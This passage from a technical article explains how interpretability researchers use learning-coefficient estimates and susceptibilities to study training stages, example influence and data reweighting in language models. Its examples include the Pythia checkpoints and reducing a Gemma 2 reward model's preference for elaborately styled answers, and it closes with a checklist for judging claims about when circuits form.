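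Another possibility is that a large model goes through so many small transitions that they blur together. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes to be more gradual in larger models, with only the largest transitions visible in λ̂. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that groups training examples by how their losses change, and finds groups that the model learns abruptly even when the total loss shows no sudden change. But if blurring were the whole explanation, individual components should develop on different schedules. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher traces of different components followed nearly the same course, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs. The effects of removing the components were much less alike, at 0.47. A high correlation over a whole run mostly reflects slow trends, so the components could still change in small steps at different times. However,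 the correlation means that measuring one component at a time may not be enough to reveal those steps.

The last possibility, and the one with the most direct support, is that the measurement is too coarse. At the settings used for Pythia, λ̂ may mostly reflect the checkpoint's loss, so a smooth loss curve would produce a smooth λ̂ curve whatever happens inside the model. Even a good estimator would have few points to work with, because the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after step 1,000, and the whole LM3 stage lasted only 2,000 steps.

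None of this implies that finer measurements would reveal stages. Testing this would require estimating λ̂ at the early checkpoints too, at several cutoffs, and using sampled weights with which the model still predicts text.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how the draws would respond to a change in the training data. Choose an observable φ, which is any number that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test set. Then mix a small share h of new data into the training distribution. This changes the loss from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus L. Each draw's weight gets an extra factor exp(−nβhΔL), so draws that do well on the new data count for more. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives

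χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where the covariance is over the original draws. A researcher can therefore predict the effect of many different data changes from one set of draws, without retraining.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter u has loss ½u², and its loss on the new data is ½(u − 1)², so ΔL = ½ − u. If φ = u, then χ equals the variance of the draws, 1/(nβ + γ), and the predicted shift in the average of u is nβh/(nβ + γ). With γ = 0 the shift is h, which is exactly the minimum of the mixed loss. With γ = nβ it is h/2. A strong pull towards the checkpoint therefore shrinks the predicted response but keeps its direction correct.

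*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced this approach for small language models. For each component, the observable is the excess loss when only that component's weights vary, so each token in its context gets a list of susceptibilities, one per component. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed 780,000 such lists for Pythia-14M and found that they form clusters people can interpret, such as sentence openings, mathematical notation and code syntax. It also reports similar structure in models of other sizes. The clusters alone don't show how the model computes anything, because tokens in similar contexts would tend to respond alike in almost any model that predicts them.

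Lee and colleagues used the same covariance to measure how training on one example, i, affects the loss on another, j. If the learner assigns probability π to one solution and 1 − π to another, the covariance gains a term π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ, where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in loss between the two solutions on each example. This term is largest in magnitude when π is ½, so the effect of one example on another can peak or change sign in the middle of a transition between solutions.

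They checked this in a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without an example gave a similar pattern, and leaving it out for only a short period did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked. In language models, Lee and colleagues report that influence between tokens changes at known stages. This is weaker evidence because it again shows only that the changes coincide in time.

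### Changing the data to change the model

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities in reverse, to find the smallest reweighting of the training data that should produce a desired change. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix, with a row for each observable and a column for each training example, and use its pseudoinverse to calculate the reweighting. In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to the examples most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, while giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation.

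In another experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms could classify the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. A Bayesian learner should prefer the algorithm with the lower λ, so Wang and Murfet found the examples that raised λ̂ more for one algorithm than for the other, changed the data accordingly and retrained. The share of models that learned each algorithm shifted. They note that the argument assumes ordinary training finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour.

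In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with about 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones, and many reward models favour long or heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, has three splits. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the worse answer has it in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. The researchers used the losses on these splits as observables and aimed to improve results on Hard and worsen them on Easy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

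| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted using 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted using 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. Overall accuracy barely changed. The second version, which treats the benchmark's subject areas separately, gained a little overall but lost more than four points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. The method used RM-Bench losses to choose the weights, so testing on RM-Bench favors it. Its diagnosis of a side effect is better evidence of understanding. Accuracy had collapsed on harmless requests that the model should answer. The weights suggested that a small class of training pairs was the cause, and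 removing the intervention on those pairs largely confirmed this.

None of this requires λ̂ to be accurate. The baseline L(w*) cancels, as it does in estimates based on the variance of the loss, and the limit of large nβ that defines λ isn't needed. For patterning, an error that scaled every susceptibility by the same factor would change only the strength of the intervention. Even in the bracket experiment, where λ̂ is the target, the researchers needed to know which examples raise it more for one algorithm than for the other. The measurements do depend on the draws varying in a way that reflects the data, and draws that can no longer predict text might not vary that way.

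Success also doesn't show that degeneracy beyond curvature matters. For small displacements on a quadratic loss, χ is minus the gradient of φ times (nβH + γI)⁻¹ times the gradient of ΔL, where I is the identity matrix. This is close to the classical influence function, which statisticians compute from the Hessian. The reward-model weights also worked without recomputation on the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a Llama model. This transfer is useful in practice, but it suggests that the weights mostly reflect the data rather than the landscape around one checkpoint.

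### How to judge a developmental claim

Suppose a researcher reports that the λ̂ curve for some head changes direction at step 8,000 because a circuit forms there. Five checks would show how seriously to take the claim.

1. Fix nβ, γ, the step size and the chain length before looking at the curve, and report the draws' average loss at every checkpoint. Then repeat the estimates at other values of nβ. On some datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the fall in λ̂ moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to steps 5,500–8,000, and they think the likely reason is that they had raised nβ from 23 to 30. If a date can move by a thousand steps, it can't support a match to within a few hundred.

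2. Compute what curvature alone predicts at the same cutoff, preferably on the same draws. It also takes no extra work to compare λ̂ with the checkpoint's own loss.

3. Control for the training step, the loss and the size of the weights, and compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints instead of whole curves. Then pair the head's λ̂ with the effect of removing some other head. When Ji and colleagues made this swap with Fisher traces, about half of the correlation remained, so that much needed no link to the particular component.

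4. Use several samples of text and several training runs. New text shows whether the turn depends on the sample, and new runs show whether it is a regular part of training or an accident of one seed.

5. Carry out an intervention that could contradict the claim, and write down the expected result first. Removing the head at the final checkpoint isn't enough, because it says nothing about when the circuit formed. The researcher should remove it at checkpoints on both sides of step 8,000 and compare the damage with that from removing similar heads. A harder test is to withhold the relevant data for a short period around that step and retrain, as Lee and colleagues did in their toy network. If the circuit forms on schedule while λ̂ stays level, or λ̂ turns as before when the circuit doesn't form, the claim is wrong.
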